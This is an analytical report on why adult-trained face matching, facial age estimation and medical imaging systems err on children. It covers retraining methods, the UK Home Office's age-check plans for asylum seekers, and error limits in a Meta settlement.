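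### Why photographs of children are scarce

A researcher who wants to photograph children needs approval from an ethics board and consent from the parents, and must then wait years for the children to grow. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act restrict what researchers may do with the photographs. Borsukiewicz and colleagues note that many biometric datasets can't be shared once privacy or consent requirements change.

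As a result, the better collections mostly stay private. The largest one listed in *Child Face Recognition at Scale* covers 16,969 Indian children and is closed to outsiders. Bahmani and Schuckers planned to let other researchers run algorithms on the school photographs through a privacy-protecting platform, but Medvedev and colleagues found the photographs still unavailable. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) lists five public image collections suitable for training software to detect minors. Two of them, which hold about two-thirds of the images, are entirely computer-generated.

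Collections of adult faces contain few children. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW) has "very few children, no babies", according to its home page. Deb and colleagues found only 199 people under 18, and none under 10, in a celebrity collection made for studying ageing.

Removing the remaining minors from training collections protects children who never agreed to be included, but it also makes the training data less like the faces a border gate will process. Removing them all is also hard. The best method in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* found 75.3% of the items depicting children in a deliberately difficult test. A developer with similar results would still hold about a quarter of the children's pictures, without knowing whose they were or the children's ages.

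The scarcity of children's photos therefore helps to cause the distribution shift and also makes it harder to detect. Developers train on adults because they can get those photos, and researchers test on adults for the same reason. Including a few children in a test set doesn't make the problem much easier to see. If one genuine pair in a hundred showed a child and the system rejected half of those pairs, overall TAR would fall by only half a percentage point. Agencies with passport photos are in a better position because they can run tests on their own computers and publish only the error rates.

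### A design that separates the causes

The test sets by Wu and colleagues suggest that it is better to keep picture quality high and vary one attribute at a time. A school could do this by photographing its pupils and staff in the same sessions with the same camera.

| What to measure | Compare these genuine pairs | With these |
|---|---|---|
| Youth | Pupils aged 6, photos a week apart | Staff aged 35, photos a week apart |
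| Growth | Pupils at 6 and again at 10 | The same pupils at 10, photos a week apart |
| Adult ageing and changes in equipment | Staff at 35 and again at 39 | The same staff at 39, photos a week apart |
| Picture quality | Pupils aged 10, hurried hand-held probe photo | The same pupils, careful probe photo from the same day |

The one-week interval keeps growth negligible while avoiding near-duplicate photos. The growth comparison should use the same probe photos throughout and change only the reference photos. Because the older reference photos show younger faces, the comparison also needs the error rate for six-year-olds photographed a week apart. If that rate is low, youth alone can't explain a high error rate between photos taken at ages 6 and 10.

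All the comparisons should use the same threshold, set on adults. The team should also measure the false match rate (FMR) separately for pupils and staff, using impostor pairs of the same age, sex and ethnic background.

The small number of children remains an obstacle. A study that compares two separate groups and counts each person once needs about 585 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in TAR between 98% and 95%, at the usual 5% significance level. The Clarkson database has 330 children in total. Comparisons that test the same children twice can use fewer people, because differences between individual faces largely cancel out.

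## Retraining and adapting the systems for children

The shortage of children's photographs also limits attempts to adapt the systems. Researchers have retrained networks on children's faces, combined several matchers, generated extra training faces and corrected the embeddings that trained networks produce. Most of these methods recover some accuracy, but it is often unclear whether they help the systems recognize young faces, match faces as children grow, or only handle one collection's camera and lighting.

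### Further training on children's faces

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished network on new data, usually in small steps. During training, a face network has a temporary output layer that holds one direction for each person in the training set. Training pulls each photo's embedding towards the direction of the right person. ArcFace, a common training loss, is

L = −log( A / (A + B) ), where A = exp(s · cos(θ + m)) and B = Σⱼ exp(s · cos θⱼ)

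Here θ is the angle between the embedding and the right person's direction, the θⱼ are the angles to everyone else's directions, s is a scaling constant, and m is a margin that makes the task harder. In most training sets nearly everyone in the sum B is an adult, so the network can reach a low loss without learning to tell children apart. When it is fine-tuned on children, everyone in B is a child, so it has to tell them apart to reach a low loss.

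For their 2017 study of Indian children, Deb and colleagues started from a FaceNet model trained on 10 million photos of 100,000 celebrities. They fine-tuned it on 3,294 photos of 1,119 children, none of whom were in the test. At a false match rate of 0.01%, the true accept rate rose from 43.9% to 57.7%, which means the network still rejected 42% of genuine pairs.

One likely limit is that the children had about three photos each, compared with roughly 100 per celebrity, which gives a network few examples of how one child's face can vary. The result also pools all time gaps. The fine-tuned FaceNet still performed poorly as children grew, losing about half its TAR between the first year and the third.

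### Combining the scores of several matchers

Score fusion puts the scores of several matchers on a common scale and merges them into one, without changing the networks. Srinivas and colleagues tried six fusion rules with their eight systems on the child celebrities. The best rule rescaled each system's scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them, which raised TAR at an FMR of 0.1% from 75.9% for the best single system to 78.2%. Three of the rules did worse than the best single system. Taking the lowest of the eight rescaled scores gave a TAR of only 46.2%, because one poor matcher could cause a genuine pair to be rejected.

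Averaging helps when the matchers make different mistakes. Suppose k equally good matchers each separate the average genuine score from the average impostor score by d standard deviations, and the scores of any two matchers have a correlation of ρ among pairs of the same kind. The separation after averaging is

d · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

Averaging the scores of eight matchers would multiply the separation between same-person and different-person scores by 2.8 if their errors were unrelated, but would increase it by less than 5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.9. Matchers trained mostly on adults and given the same outdated reference photo probably share many errors, and averaging cannot remove a drop in score that affects all of them.

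The eight systems also differed widely in accuracy, yet the average gave each the same weight. In the Indian study, where the two matchers were about equally accurate, fusion gained more than six points after one year. The 2.3-point gain on the celebrities may be slightly overstated, since Srinivas and colleagues picked the best rule on the same photos they used to measure the gain.

### Synthetic faces as training data

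In January 2026 Hossain and Schuckers tested whether computer-generated faces could make up for the lack of real ones. They set aside 20% of the Clarkson schoolchildren for testing and used the other 80% for training. They compared three versions of MagFace: the original, one fine-tuned on the real training photos, and one fine-tuned on those photos plus 3,500 generated faces. These came from StyleGAN2-ADA, an image generator designed for small datasets, which they trained only on photos of the training children. They used a commercial matcher to compare each generated face with the real photos and discarded any that looked too much like a real child.

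| Time gap | Original MagFace | Real photos | Real and synthetic photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18% | 0.73% | 0.07% |
| 36 months | 2.49% | 1.83% | 0.98% |
| Rise over 30 months | 1.31 points | 1.10 points | 0.91 points |

*Equal error rates.*

The table only partly supports Hossain and Schuckers' description of the synthetic faces as a stabiliser against growth. At 36 months the third version beats the original by 1.51 points, but it already leads by 1.11 points at six months, when the children have hardly grown. The rise over time shrinks by less than a third. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from handling these children's faces, or these classrooms, better in general.

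Hossain and Schuckers attribute the gain to the synthetic faces supplying in-between stages of the training children's growth while preserving their identities. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with their method. The generator produced faces at random, with no identity attached, and the filter removed the ones that most resembled the training children. The study doesn't explain how the remaining faces got the identity labels that fine-tuning needs. If each counted as a new person with a single photo, they could teach the network to tell young faces apart but not how any one child grows.

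A generator could instead make labelled images of one invented child at several ages, but the usable age range depends on which face matcher is used to set it. In *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, EdgeFace-S matched faces across wider age changes than IResNet50 did, and still recognised children's faces after they were digitally aged to 30.

The test group was a fifth of the database, which is only 46 or 66 children, depending on whether the team used the version with 231 children or the one with 330. An error rate of 0.07% is about one genuine pair in 1,400, but a few dozen children are too few to establish a rate that low for children in general. Even if none of 50 children ever failed, up to about 6% of other children might. Hossain and Schuckers leave to future work a test on children from another collection and the obvious comparison with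 simpler ways of varying the real photos.

### Training a network to ignore the date

The toddler study by Hossain, Sumi and Schuckers used a method from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015). It trains a network to keep the information a task needs while removing any sign of which dataset, or domain, an input came from. In the toddler study, the domains were the seven photo sessions.

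```
                                +--> identity branch --> which child?
MagFace embedding --> encoder --+
                                +--> session branch ---> which session?
                                     (gradient reversed on the way back)
```

The encoder turns each MagFace embedding into a new one. The identity branch tries to name the child from the new embedding, and the session branch tries to name the session. Adapted to this set-up, in which every training photo has both labels, the loss of Ganin and colleagues is

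E = L_identity − λ · L_session

Each L is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the branch gives to the correct answer, and λ sets how much weight the session branch has. Training adjusts the encoder and the identity branch to lower E. It adjusts the session branch to raise E, which means getting better at naming the session. With a step size μ, the encoder's weights θ change by

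θ ← θ − μ ( ∂L_identity/∂θ − λ · ∂L_session/∂θ )

The minus sign inside the brackets represents the reversed gradient. Ordinary training would change the encoder to help both branches. Here, a layer between the encoder and the session branch passes the embedding forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, so the encoder changes to make the session harder to guess. If this succeeds completely and the seven sessions are equally common, the session branch can only guess among them, and its loss settles at ln 7, or about 1.95.

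*Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* reports these TARs at an FMR of 0.1% for children enrolled at two and a half to three years:

| Time gap | Original MagFace | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 16–20 months | 54.2% | 66.3% |
| 20–24 months | 51.1% | 63.6% |

More than a third of genuine pairs still failed at the longest gap, and the evidence for the improvement is weak. The team trained on 80% of the 30 children and tested on the remaining 20%, about six children, or an average of one for each of the six age groups at enrolment. Six children form only 15 different impostor pairs, far too few to check an FMR of 0.1%.

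The comparison may also be mismatched, because the figures for the original MagFace match those in the study's main table to the decimal, and that table appears to cover all 30 children. If so, the comparison uses about 30 children before adaptation and about six afterwards, and part of the gain could reflect which children were in the smaller group.

### What "invariant to time" can mean

A matcher needs each child's embedding to stay in the same place as the child grows. The session branch enforces a weaker condition, that the embeddings of all the children, taken together, have the same distribution in every session. If two girls exchanged places in the embedding space between sessions, the distribution would not change and the session branch would not detect the swap, but the matcher would confuse the girls.

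*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a precise version of this problem. The old data are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 for the upper half. The new data are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 for the lower half. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" classifies both sets perfectly. Adding 1 to the old data and subtracting 1 from the new makes both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1. Without their labels the two sets are now indistinguishable, but the labels are reversed. Any rule that is right about a point in one set is wrong about it in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

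In that example, nothing ties the new data to their labels. The toddler study had identity labels in every session, so the identity branch would have penalised such a swap among the 24 or so training children. It does not protect against swaps between children the network has never processed, which would include every child in a real clinic.

Growth also carries information about who someone is. Two boys may look alike at age one and differ clearly at three because one of them has developed his father's long jaw. An encoder that discards whatever changes over time may discard the jaw, which would help tell the boys apart in photos taken at three. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues more generally that forcing representations to match across domains is too strict a requirement and can destroy information that the label depends on. The toddler study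 reports results after adaptation only for gaps of 16 months or more, so it doesn't show whether adaptation reduced accuracy at shorter gaps.

### Ageing the embedding

Another approach keeps the age information and uses it. In *Finding Missing Children*, Deb, Aggarwal and Jain (2019) trained a small add-on that takes the embedding of a child's photo, the child's age in it and a target age, and predicts the embedding at the target age. Training minimised the squared distance between the prediction and the embedding of a real photo of the same child at the target age. The original network's weights do not change.

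They tested the add-on with annual school portraits of 9,196 children aged 2 to 20, matching each test child's youngest photo against the oldest. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it raised the true accept rate from 81.3% to 89.3% for CosFace and from 37.7% to 48.9% for FaceNet. On the child celebrities, CosFace's rate rose only from 49.6% to 51.6%, a gain smaller than the usual variation between test groups.

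The add-on has only linear layers, so for a given pair of ages it can only add the same shift to every child's embedding. It can correct for average growth between four and twelve, but not for one boy's long jaw. It also needs both ages, which a passport supplies but which police would have to guess for an unidentified teenager.

The study includes two real cases. Carlina White was abducted from a New York hospital at 19 days old and found at 23. When the team added her baby photo to a collection of 12,873 faces and searched with an adult photo of her, CosFace ranked the right photo 3,069th, and the add-on moved it up to 268th. For Richard Wayne Landers, abducted at five and found at 24, the add-on moved the right photo from 23rd to first. Two cases cannot establish a success rate, but they suggest how much work a human reviewer would still have.

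### Whether the features or the final decision is at fault

If a network's features already contain the information needed to recognise a child, adjusting only the final layer, which takes little compute, may be enough. If the features have lost that information, only retraining the network will help. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, an October 2026 audit of expression recognition, tested this on five systems trained on adults. Their final layer is a linear classifier that uses the features to sort faces into categories such as fear or surprise.

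The team froze each network and trained only a new linear layer on its features, using photos of 108 children. On 46 other children from the same collection, accuracy rose from 48–66% to 75–91%. OpenFace 3.0, initially the least accurate, rose from 48.4% to 85.9%. The features therefore already contained information about the children's expressions, but the original final layers used it badly. For example, the systems tended to classify the dropped jaw of an open mouth as surprise. Retraining part of one network as well as the final layer gave 80% accuracy on the same collection, less than the 86.5% from changing the final layer alone.

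The new layer was trained on data from the same collection as the test data, so some of the gain may come from adapting to that collection's poses and labels rather than to children's faces. A similar refit on a new collection of adults might also have raised accuracy. When the team trained the layer on three collections of children and tested it on a fourth, the average gain ranged from five points to below zero. The audit's advice is to collect data where the system will be used, and data from 10 to 25 children gave most of the benefit.

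Identity matching has no such final layer, because developers discard the output layer after training, leaving only the comparison of two embeddings and the threshold. Michalski's age-specific thresholds showed that changing the threshold alone does not close the gap. Changing the comparison works better. The linear add-on for ageing embeddings recovered eight points of TAR for CosFace without changing the network, so the frozen features must have contained some of the information that seemed to be missing.

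Researchers could test directly how much more information about children's identity the features contain. *Position* (2026) describes a suitable method, which it used to check whether age-estimation networks contain identity information. The method freezes a network's features and trains a new face recognition head on them. The paper stresses that the result shows what the features contain, not what the original system does with them. Researchers could train a new head on MagFace's frozen features using a large set of photos of children as they grow, then test it on different children from another collection. If accuracy stayed low, the features would be the more likely problem.

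### The cost to adults

A network has limited capacity, so making it better at recognizing children could make it worse at recognizing adults. The most direct evidence comes from Medvedev and colleagues, who trained the same network from scratch on a large collection of celebrity photos, with and without added photos of 2,000 children, and measured the false non-match rate (FNMR) on several tests.

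| Test | FNMR without added children | FNMR with added children |
|---|---|---|
| Other children | 25.3% | 5.3% |
| Adults, ordinary web photos (LFW) | 0.36% | 0.40% |
| Adults, large age gaps (CALFW) | 12.6% | 14.8% |
| Adults, different poses (CPLFW) | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| Mostly adults, 30-year gaps (AgeDB-30) | 17.1% | 16.8% |

*At an FMR of 1%.*

Retraining seems to reduce accuracy on adults only slightly, and the effect varies by test. On ordinary web photos, the change amounts to one extra rejection in 3,000 pairs. The worse result on adults with large age gaps is more concerning, but results on the other two tests improved slightly, and each result comes from a single training run.

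The gain for children is less impressive than it looks, because the network was weak before children were added to its training data. Three public networks of the same size, which other teams had trained on the same celebrities without adding children, had FNMRs of 3.3% to 7.3% on the same child test. Better training on adults had achieved about as much as adding children did.

Elsewhere the results are mixed. Fine-tuning CosFace's last layer on children lowered its search accuracy on a public collection of people aged 0 to 69 from 94.9% to 93.7%, while the ageing add-on raised it to 95.9%. In the expression audit, the new final layer lowered scores for adults by at most 1.5 points. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) found that correcting expression recognition for elderly people sometimes made it worse for children and younger adults. The 2017 fine-tuning study, the synthetic-face study and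 the toddler study report no test of their adapted networks on adults.

None of the face-matching studies measured children and adults at one shared threshold, although most systems use one. Retraining can shift the scores of both groups, so an agency would have to set its threshold again and recheck the adults' FMR. It could avoid any loss of accuracy for adults by keeping the old network for them and using the adapted one for children, but embeddings from two separately trained networks are not comparable. To match a woman of 20 with her photo from age 12, the agency would have to run both photos through the same network, which it can do only if it kept the original photo as well as the embedding.

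## Estimating the age of young asylum seekers in the United Kingdom

Face matching needs an earlier photo. Many young people who seek asylum in the United Kingdom have no such photo on file and no document with a date of birth, and officials must first decide whether they are under 18. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, plans to help its officers with software that estimates age from a face. Most of the photos used to test this software differ from the ones it would process in use, as do most of those used to test face matching.

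### An age instead of a match

Facial age estimation takes a single photo and outputs an age, such as 19, whereas face matching compares a photo with a reference photo and outputs a similarity score. Both use a neural network to turn the face into a list of numbers, but developers train age estimation networks on photos labelled with ages instead of identities.

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age. The lowest error on visa photos in NIST's tests has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1 since 2014, according to the UK Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026).

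A program's mean absolute error is a poor guide to how often it will mistake children for adults, or adults for children. Suppose two programs each have a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, roughly the figure the Home Office gives for the best systems between ages 16 and 18. One guesses exactly 2.5 years too high for everybody and so judges every 16- and 17-year-old to be an adult, while the other guesses exactly 2.5 years too low and judges all of them to be children.

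Shops and websites allow for error with a challenge age, a cut-off set above the legal one. A shop that may sell alcohol only to over-18s might ask for proof of age from anyone the software estimates is under 25. This works because a 22-year-old customer can usually show a driving licence, which an asylum seeker without papers cannot do.

### What the Home Office plans

The Home Office published its guide on 29 May 2026. It is testing the technology during 2026 and intends to use it at the border from 2027. Cognitec, a face recognition company in Dresden, is supplying it under a contract that Biometric Update puts at £322,000.

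Immigration officers make the first decision about a person's age, often just after a crossing in a small boat. They will use the software only if they have some doubt that the person is a child. It will give them an estimated age, which they will consider alongside the person's appearance, demeanour and any views from social workers before deciding.

Under the current rules, officers may treat a person as an adult without further enquiry only if two of them independently find that appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest the person is "significantly over 18". Otherwise they must treat the person as a child and refer the case to a local authority, which often carries out a fuller assessment.

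The guide doesn't give the challenge age that officers would use. It mentions a margin "similar to" the one officers already allow, and 25 as a common choice for retailers. It also doesn't specify what should happen when the officers and the software disagree. *WIRED*'s *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers' Faces for Age Checks* reports that the Home Office did not answer questions about how it would use the tool. A spokesperson said that the department would always treat people as children "in cases of uncertainty" until a further assessment. The effect of that promise depends on what counts as uncertainty. If two officers think a boy is 22 and the software puts him at 17, his treatment depends on whether the estimate creates a doubt that they must resolve in his favour.

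Officers already make many mistakes. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counts 6,400 age decisions in the year to March 2026. Officers initially judged 43% of the people to be adults. Of those judged adults between July and December 2025, 17% later turned out to be children. The true share may be higher, because children who are never reassessed stay in the figures as adults.

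### The Home Office's own test

The Home Office had tested seven algorithms by April 2025. It refused a freedom of information request for the results, but the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy and described it in *Asylum by Algorithm* and an accompanying account of its methods.

The test used 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. A smaller set showed asylum seekers, including about 500 people photographed at their first encounter with officials. The Home Office found those photos "routinely worse" than pictures of the same people taken months later.

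The results mainly concern the best of the seven algorithms, which may or may not be Cognitec's:

- It tended to overestimate the age of minors, and put the average 17-year-old at 18 or over.
- It was less accurate on female faces.
- Its average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups.
- For girls under 18 from sub-Saharan Africa, the average error was 4.6 years.

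An overestimate of 4.6 years would make a 14-year-old girl an adult. The average error alone doesn't show how often this happens, but the tendency to overestimate minors' ages suggests that many of the errors were upward. The problem is especially serious because sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group of asylum seekers whose age officials questioned in 2025.

### Cognitec's results on American photographs

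NIST publishes a report card for each algorithm it tests. NIST (2026) covers the version that Cognitec submitted on 30 April, using four sets of photos, two of which are particularly relevant. The application photos are taken at interviews in US immigration offices, with a plain background and glasses removed. Immigration officers take the border photos with webcams, and these often show turned heads and poor light. The eyes in the border photos are on average 38 pixels apart, compared with 69 in NIST's visa photos.

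Lighthouse Reports extracted the numbers behind the charts on the report card. Cognitec's algorithm estimated that more than a third of 16-year-olds were 18 or over in the application photos, and more than two-thirds in the border photos. The report card has no separate chart for 17-year-olds, but their rate is almost certainly higher, since an estimate just one year too high would classify them as adults.

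Region of birth made a large difference too. Across NIST's photo sets, the algorithm classified more than half of 16-year-olds born in West Africa as adults, but fewer than a quarter of those born in Eastern Europe. Europeans made up less than 2% of the asylum seekers who had age assessments in 2025. The effect of sex was less consistent. Boys were more likely than girls to be classified as adults in the border photos, but less likely in the application photos.

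Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that all the algorithms in NIST's test show demographic bias, that its own algorithm shows little compared with others of similar accuracy, and that the causes are complex and often involve image quality. It is working on the problem, partly by using more varied training data. Cognitec (2025) had announced that an earlier version had the best average rank in NIST's test across both sexes and six regions. Both claims about its performance can be true while the error rate at age 16 remains high, because they only compare its algorithm with others.

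Other 2026 results show how effective a wide margin can be. NIST's "Challenge 25" measure is the share of 14- to 17-year-olds whom an algorithm puts above 25. The German company Dermalog had the best result in May, 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Two years earlier, the best of the first six developers scored 4.7% on application photos and 13% on border photos, as Biometric Update reported at the time. In September, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) found that the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the demographic group, the image resolution and the cut-off.

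### How the border differs from the tests

The Home Office would use the software on people and photos that differ from most of its test data in several ways.

| Difference | What testers have measured |
|---|---|
| Origin | The Home Office and NIST both found large differences between regions |
| Camera, pose and lighting | NIST has results for good and poor photos, but of different people |
| Hardship before the photo | The Home Office suspected an effect but could not isolate it |
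| Selection of doubtful cases by officers | Neither test, as published or reported, covers this |

Even the measurements by origin are incomplete, since the countries NIST lists under its six regions don't include Eritrea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. The charities are mainly concerned about children from Sudan and Somalia, whom NIST places in its East African group, so the East African figure is a closer match than the much-quoted West African one.

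The jump from one-third to two-thirds between the application and border photos suggests that picture quality matters a great deal. However, the people in the two sets may also differ in origin and other respects, so the jump is not an exact measure of the effect of a bad camera.

Hunger, exhaustion, sun and fear may make a teenager look older, and the Home Office's report notes that such stress appears to affect accuracy. Its 500 first-encounter photos could have helped measure this effect, since it also had later pictures of the same people. But both picture quality and the people's health had improved by then, and the testers couldn't tell which change mattered more. A cleaner test would be to photograph new arrivals with both a good and a poor camera on the first day, and again after some weeks of rest. Comparing the two cameras' photos from the same day would show the effect of picture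 quality, and comparing each camera's earlier and later photos would show the effect of recovery.

How officers choose whom to scan may matter as much as any of these. They will scan only people whose claimed age they doubt, so the 16-year-olds they scan will tend to be those who look older, such as boys with a beard and a heavy jaw. Error rates for all 16-year-olds are therefore likely to understate the errors among those scanned. The software also relies on appearance, so it will tend to overestimate the ages of the same children as the officers do. An officer who treats its estimate as an independent second opinion will be too confident.

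Testing the accuracy of facial age estimation on asylum seekers requires knowing their true ages, which are missing in the disputed cases. Testers can use people whose documents turn up later, but they may differ from people whose documents are never found.

### A safety margin in numbers

Suppose the software overestimates the age of 17-year-olds by one year on average, and its estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. The mean absolute error would then be 2.5 years, the figure in the Home Office guide. If the same assumptions held for 16-year-olds, the software would estimate that 37% of them were 18 or over, in line with Cognitec's result on good photos.

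The software's age estimates for 17-year-olds average 18, with a standard deviation of three years. A cut-off at 21 is therefore one standard deviation above the average. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the software will wrongly classify about 16% of 17-year-olds as adults.

Cognitec's algorithm gave estimates over 18 for two-thirds of 16-year-olds in border photos. For poor photos, an average overestimate of 3.3 years, with the same standard deviation of three years, would reproduce that share. The last column assumes that estimates for 25-year-olds are right on average, also with a standard deviation of three years.

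| Cut-off | 17-year-olds judged adults, good photos | 17-year-olds judged adults, poor photos | 25-year-olds judged minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50% | 78% | 1% |
| 21 | 16% | 41% | 9% |
| 25 | 1% | 6% | 50% |

A cut-off of 18 is useless for protecting children, even with good photos. Raising it to 25 nearly solves that problem, but the software then classifies half of all 25-year-olds as minors. With that margin, the software loses most of its value for adults closer to 18. If it also overestimates 19-year-olds by a year, it places 63% of them below 21 and 95% below 25. An adult who claims to be 17 is more likely to be believed at 19 than at 30, so the software would help least with the most plausible false claims.

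Lighthouse Reports calculated that a West African 16-year-old is more than twice as likely as an East European one to pass as an adult at a cut-off of 18, but more than ten times as likely at 24. It treats this as a drawback of raising the challenge age. The ratio grows largely because a higher cut-off leaves only the tails of the two groups' age estimates. If 55% of one group's estimates and 22% of the other's are above 18, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of three years, then 3.0% and 0.3% are above 24. The ratio rises from 2.5 to about 11, while the gap falls from 33 percentage points to under 3. The higher cut-off spares far more West African children than East European ones from being classed as adults, so the ratio is a poor reason to reject it.

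### The government's case and the objections

The government argues that officers must already judge age by eye, quickly and under pressure, and that an estimate with known limits lets them check their judgement. It also considers the software cheaper, faster and less intrusive than X-rays or MRI scans, which it is no longer pursuing. Mistaking an adult for a child also matters, because the adult may then be housed or taught with children. The Home Office has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review its testing and trial reports.

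Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026) announced an open letter in which 63 organisations asked the Home Office to stop. They object to the software's inaccuracy and discrimination, the possible loss of privacy, and the secrecy around the plans. The Home Office responds to such criticism by saying that the tool is only "assistive" and doesn't overrule human judgement. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch finds this little reassurance because people tend to trust a computer over their own judgement (automation bias).

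Maddie Harris of Humans for Rights Network described the software as a cheap process that would legitimise decisions officials have already made (*AI age checks risk 'adultifying' refugee children*, The News International, 2026). The same article cites a charity's count of 755 children wrongly classed as adults in 2025. In a statement reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, social workers took the more limited position that the estimate should not be the sole or deciding reason to class someone as an adult. The Home Office agrees on paper, so the dispute is about how much weight officers would give the estimate in practice.

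The legal objection concerns officers' use of the tool in the first age decision, which, as Jha (2026) points out in *Classified Before Heard*, determines almost everything that follows. A young person classed as an adult goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and loses safeguards such as having a responsible adult at the asylum interview. They cannot appeal the decision and can only seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether it was lawful. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld the policy of letting officers make this decision from appearance and demeanour, holding that people should challenge individual mistakes rather than the policy. Jha adds that calling the tool "assistive" keeps it outside most rules for high-risk AI.

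The plan lacks two independent checks. The Home Office disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age assessment shortly before announcing the plan. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, suspects that ministers wanted to avoid its criticism. In October 2026 the campaign group Foxglove complained in *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026) that the Home Office was refusing to publish its impact assessments.

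Officers also make many mistakes, so the error rates that critics cite don't prove that the software would make decisions worse. A decisive test would compare officers working alone with officers who have the software's estimate, on the same disputed cases. The tests described so far measured only the algorithms, so the Home Office's claim that the tool will improve decisions is unsupported until it publishes such a comparison.

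Officers could avoid much of the danger by treating a low age estimate as a reason to class someone as a child, but never treating a high one as evidence of adulthood. If they followed this rule strictly, the estimates could not increase the number of children classed as adults. However, more adults would be classed as children, and the rule would do little to "crack down on fake claims", one of the government's stated aims.

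### Error limits in the Meta settlement

Numerical limits already apply to deciding the age of Facebook and Instagram users, a much less drastic decision than deciding the age of an asylum seeker. On 26 August 2026, US state attorneys general announced a settlement with Meta over harm to young users of the two platforms. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists age checks and an independent auditor among the settlement's terms. A federal judge entered the consent judgment the same day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*.

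Press reports usually give the limits as 3% for ages 13 to 15 and 10% for ages 16 and 17. The clause itself, which EFF (2026), a digital rights group, quotes in full, is more lenient towards methods that Meta develops itself:

| Method and deadline | Aged 13–15 passed as adults | Aged 16–17 passed as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from another company, within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own, within one year | 7% | 14% |
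| Meta's own, within two years | 5% | 10% |

The limits do not count teenagers who cheat the check. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts this with New York's rules, which count inconclusive results as errors and require platforms to detect 98% of cheating attempts. The settlement also sets no limit on the share of adults wrongly judged to be minors, who must appeal or accept a restricted account. Meta can therefore meet the limits by raising its cut-off.

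Under the assumptions of the worked example, the software would need a cut-off of about 22 with good photos and 24 with poor ones to limit the share of 17-year-olds misjudged as adults to 10%. It would then misjudge about 15% of 25-year-olds as minors with good photos and 39% with poor ones. Meta has an easier task because its methods do not have to rely on faces alone.

A similar limit would at least force the Home Office to choose a challenge age and test it each year on photos from the border. The Home Office would also need separate limits by origin and sex, which Meta's clause lacks. Without them, the software could pass 40% of the children in one group as adults and still have an average error rate below 10%, if that group made up a tenth of the total and the error rate among the rest was 6%.

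## Adult-trained medical and speech systems used on children

Most of the systems described so far work from photographs of faces. Developers also train most software for reading X-rays and transcribing speech on adults, and hospitals and schools want to use it on children. If this software also makes more errors on children, the cause is unlikely to be specific to faces. These systems test only the effect of being young, because each processes a single X-ray or recording without comparing it to an earlier one that the child may have outgrown.

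### An adult chest X-ray program on 958 children

Lunit INSIGHT CXR is a commercial program that checks chest X-rays for ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). Its developers trained it on 262,445 X-rays of adults. It gives each finding a score from 0 to 100 and flags scores above 15, a threshold chosen for adults. Its European clearance covers patients aged 14 and over.

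Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, ran the program on X-rays of 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a German university hospital. A radiologist determined the correct reading of each X-ray with the help of laboratory results, CT scans and medical histories. Two hundred of the children had at least one relevant finding. At least one author is affiliated with Lunit, but the company did not help design the study or analyze its results.

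| | Ages 2–6 | Ages 7–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 509 | 449 |
| Sensitivity (share of children with a finding whom the program flagged) | 88.1% | 86.2% |
| Specificity (share of children without one whom it left unflagged) | 74.0% | 90.3% |
| Share of flagged children who had a finding | 57.0% | 56.8% |

*At the adult threshold. The study's abstract gives 87.5% and 82.3% for the older group's sensitivity and specificity, but those figures are for all ages together.*

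The extra errors in younger children were false alarms. Among children with no relevant finding, the program flagged about one in four of those aged 2 to 6, compared with one in ten of the older children. Agarwal and colleagues suspect the thymus, a chest gland that is large in early childhood and can look like an enlarged heart or a mass. They also suspect the lung's blood vessels, which stand out when children are X-rayed lying down.

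A doctor who tracked only the share of flags that were right would have missed this difference, because it was 57% in both groups. The published rates imply that about 28% of the younger children had a finding, compared with 13% of the older ones. If findings had been as rare among the younger children as among the older ones, only about a third of the younger children's flags would have been right. Such a difference in how common findings are is called label shift. It leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged but changes the share of flags that are right.

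Agarwal and colleagues also found that a threshold of 44.5 gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on these children. Using it instead of the adult threshold would reduce false alarms from 134 to about 58 but raise the number of missed children from 25 to 40. The results would probably be slightly worse on other children, because the team chose and tested the threshold on the same group.

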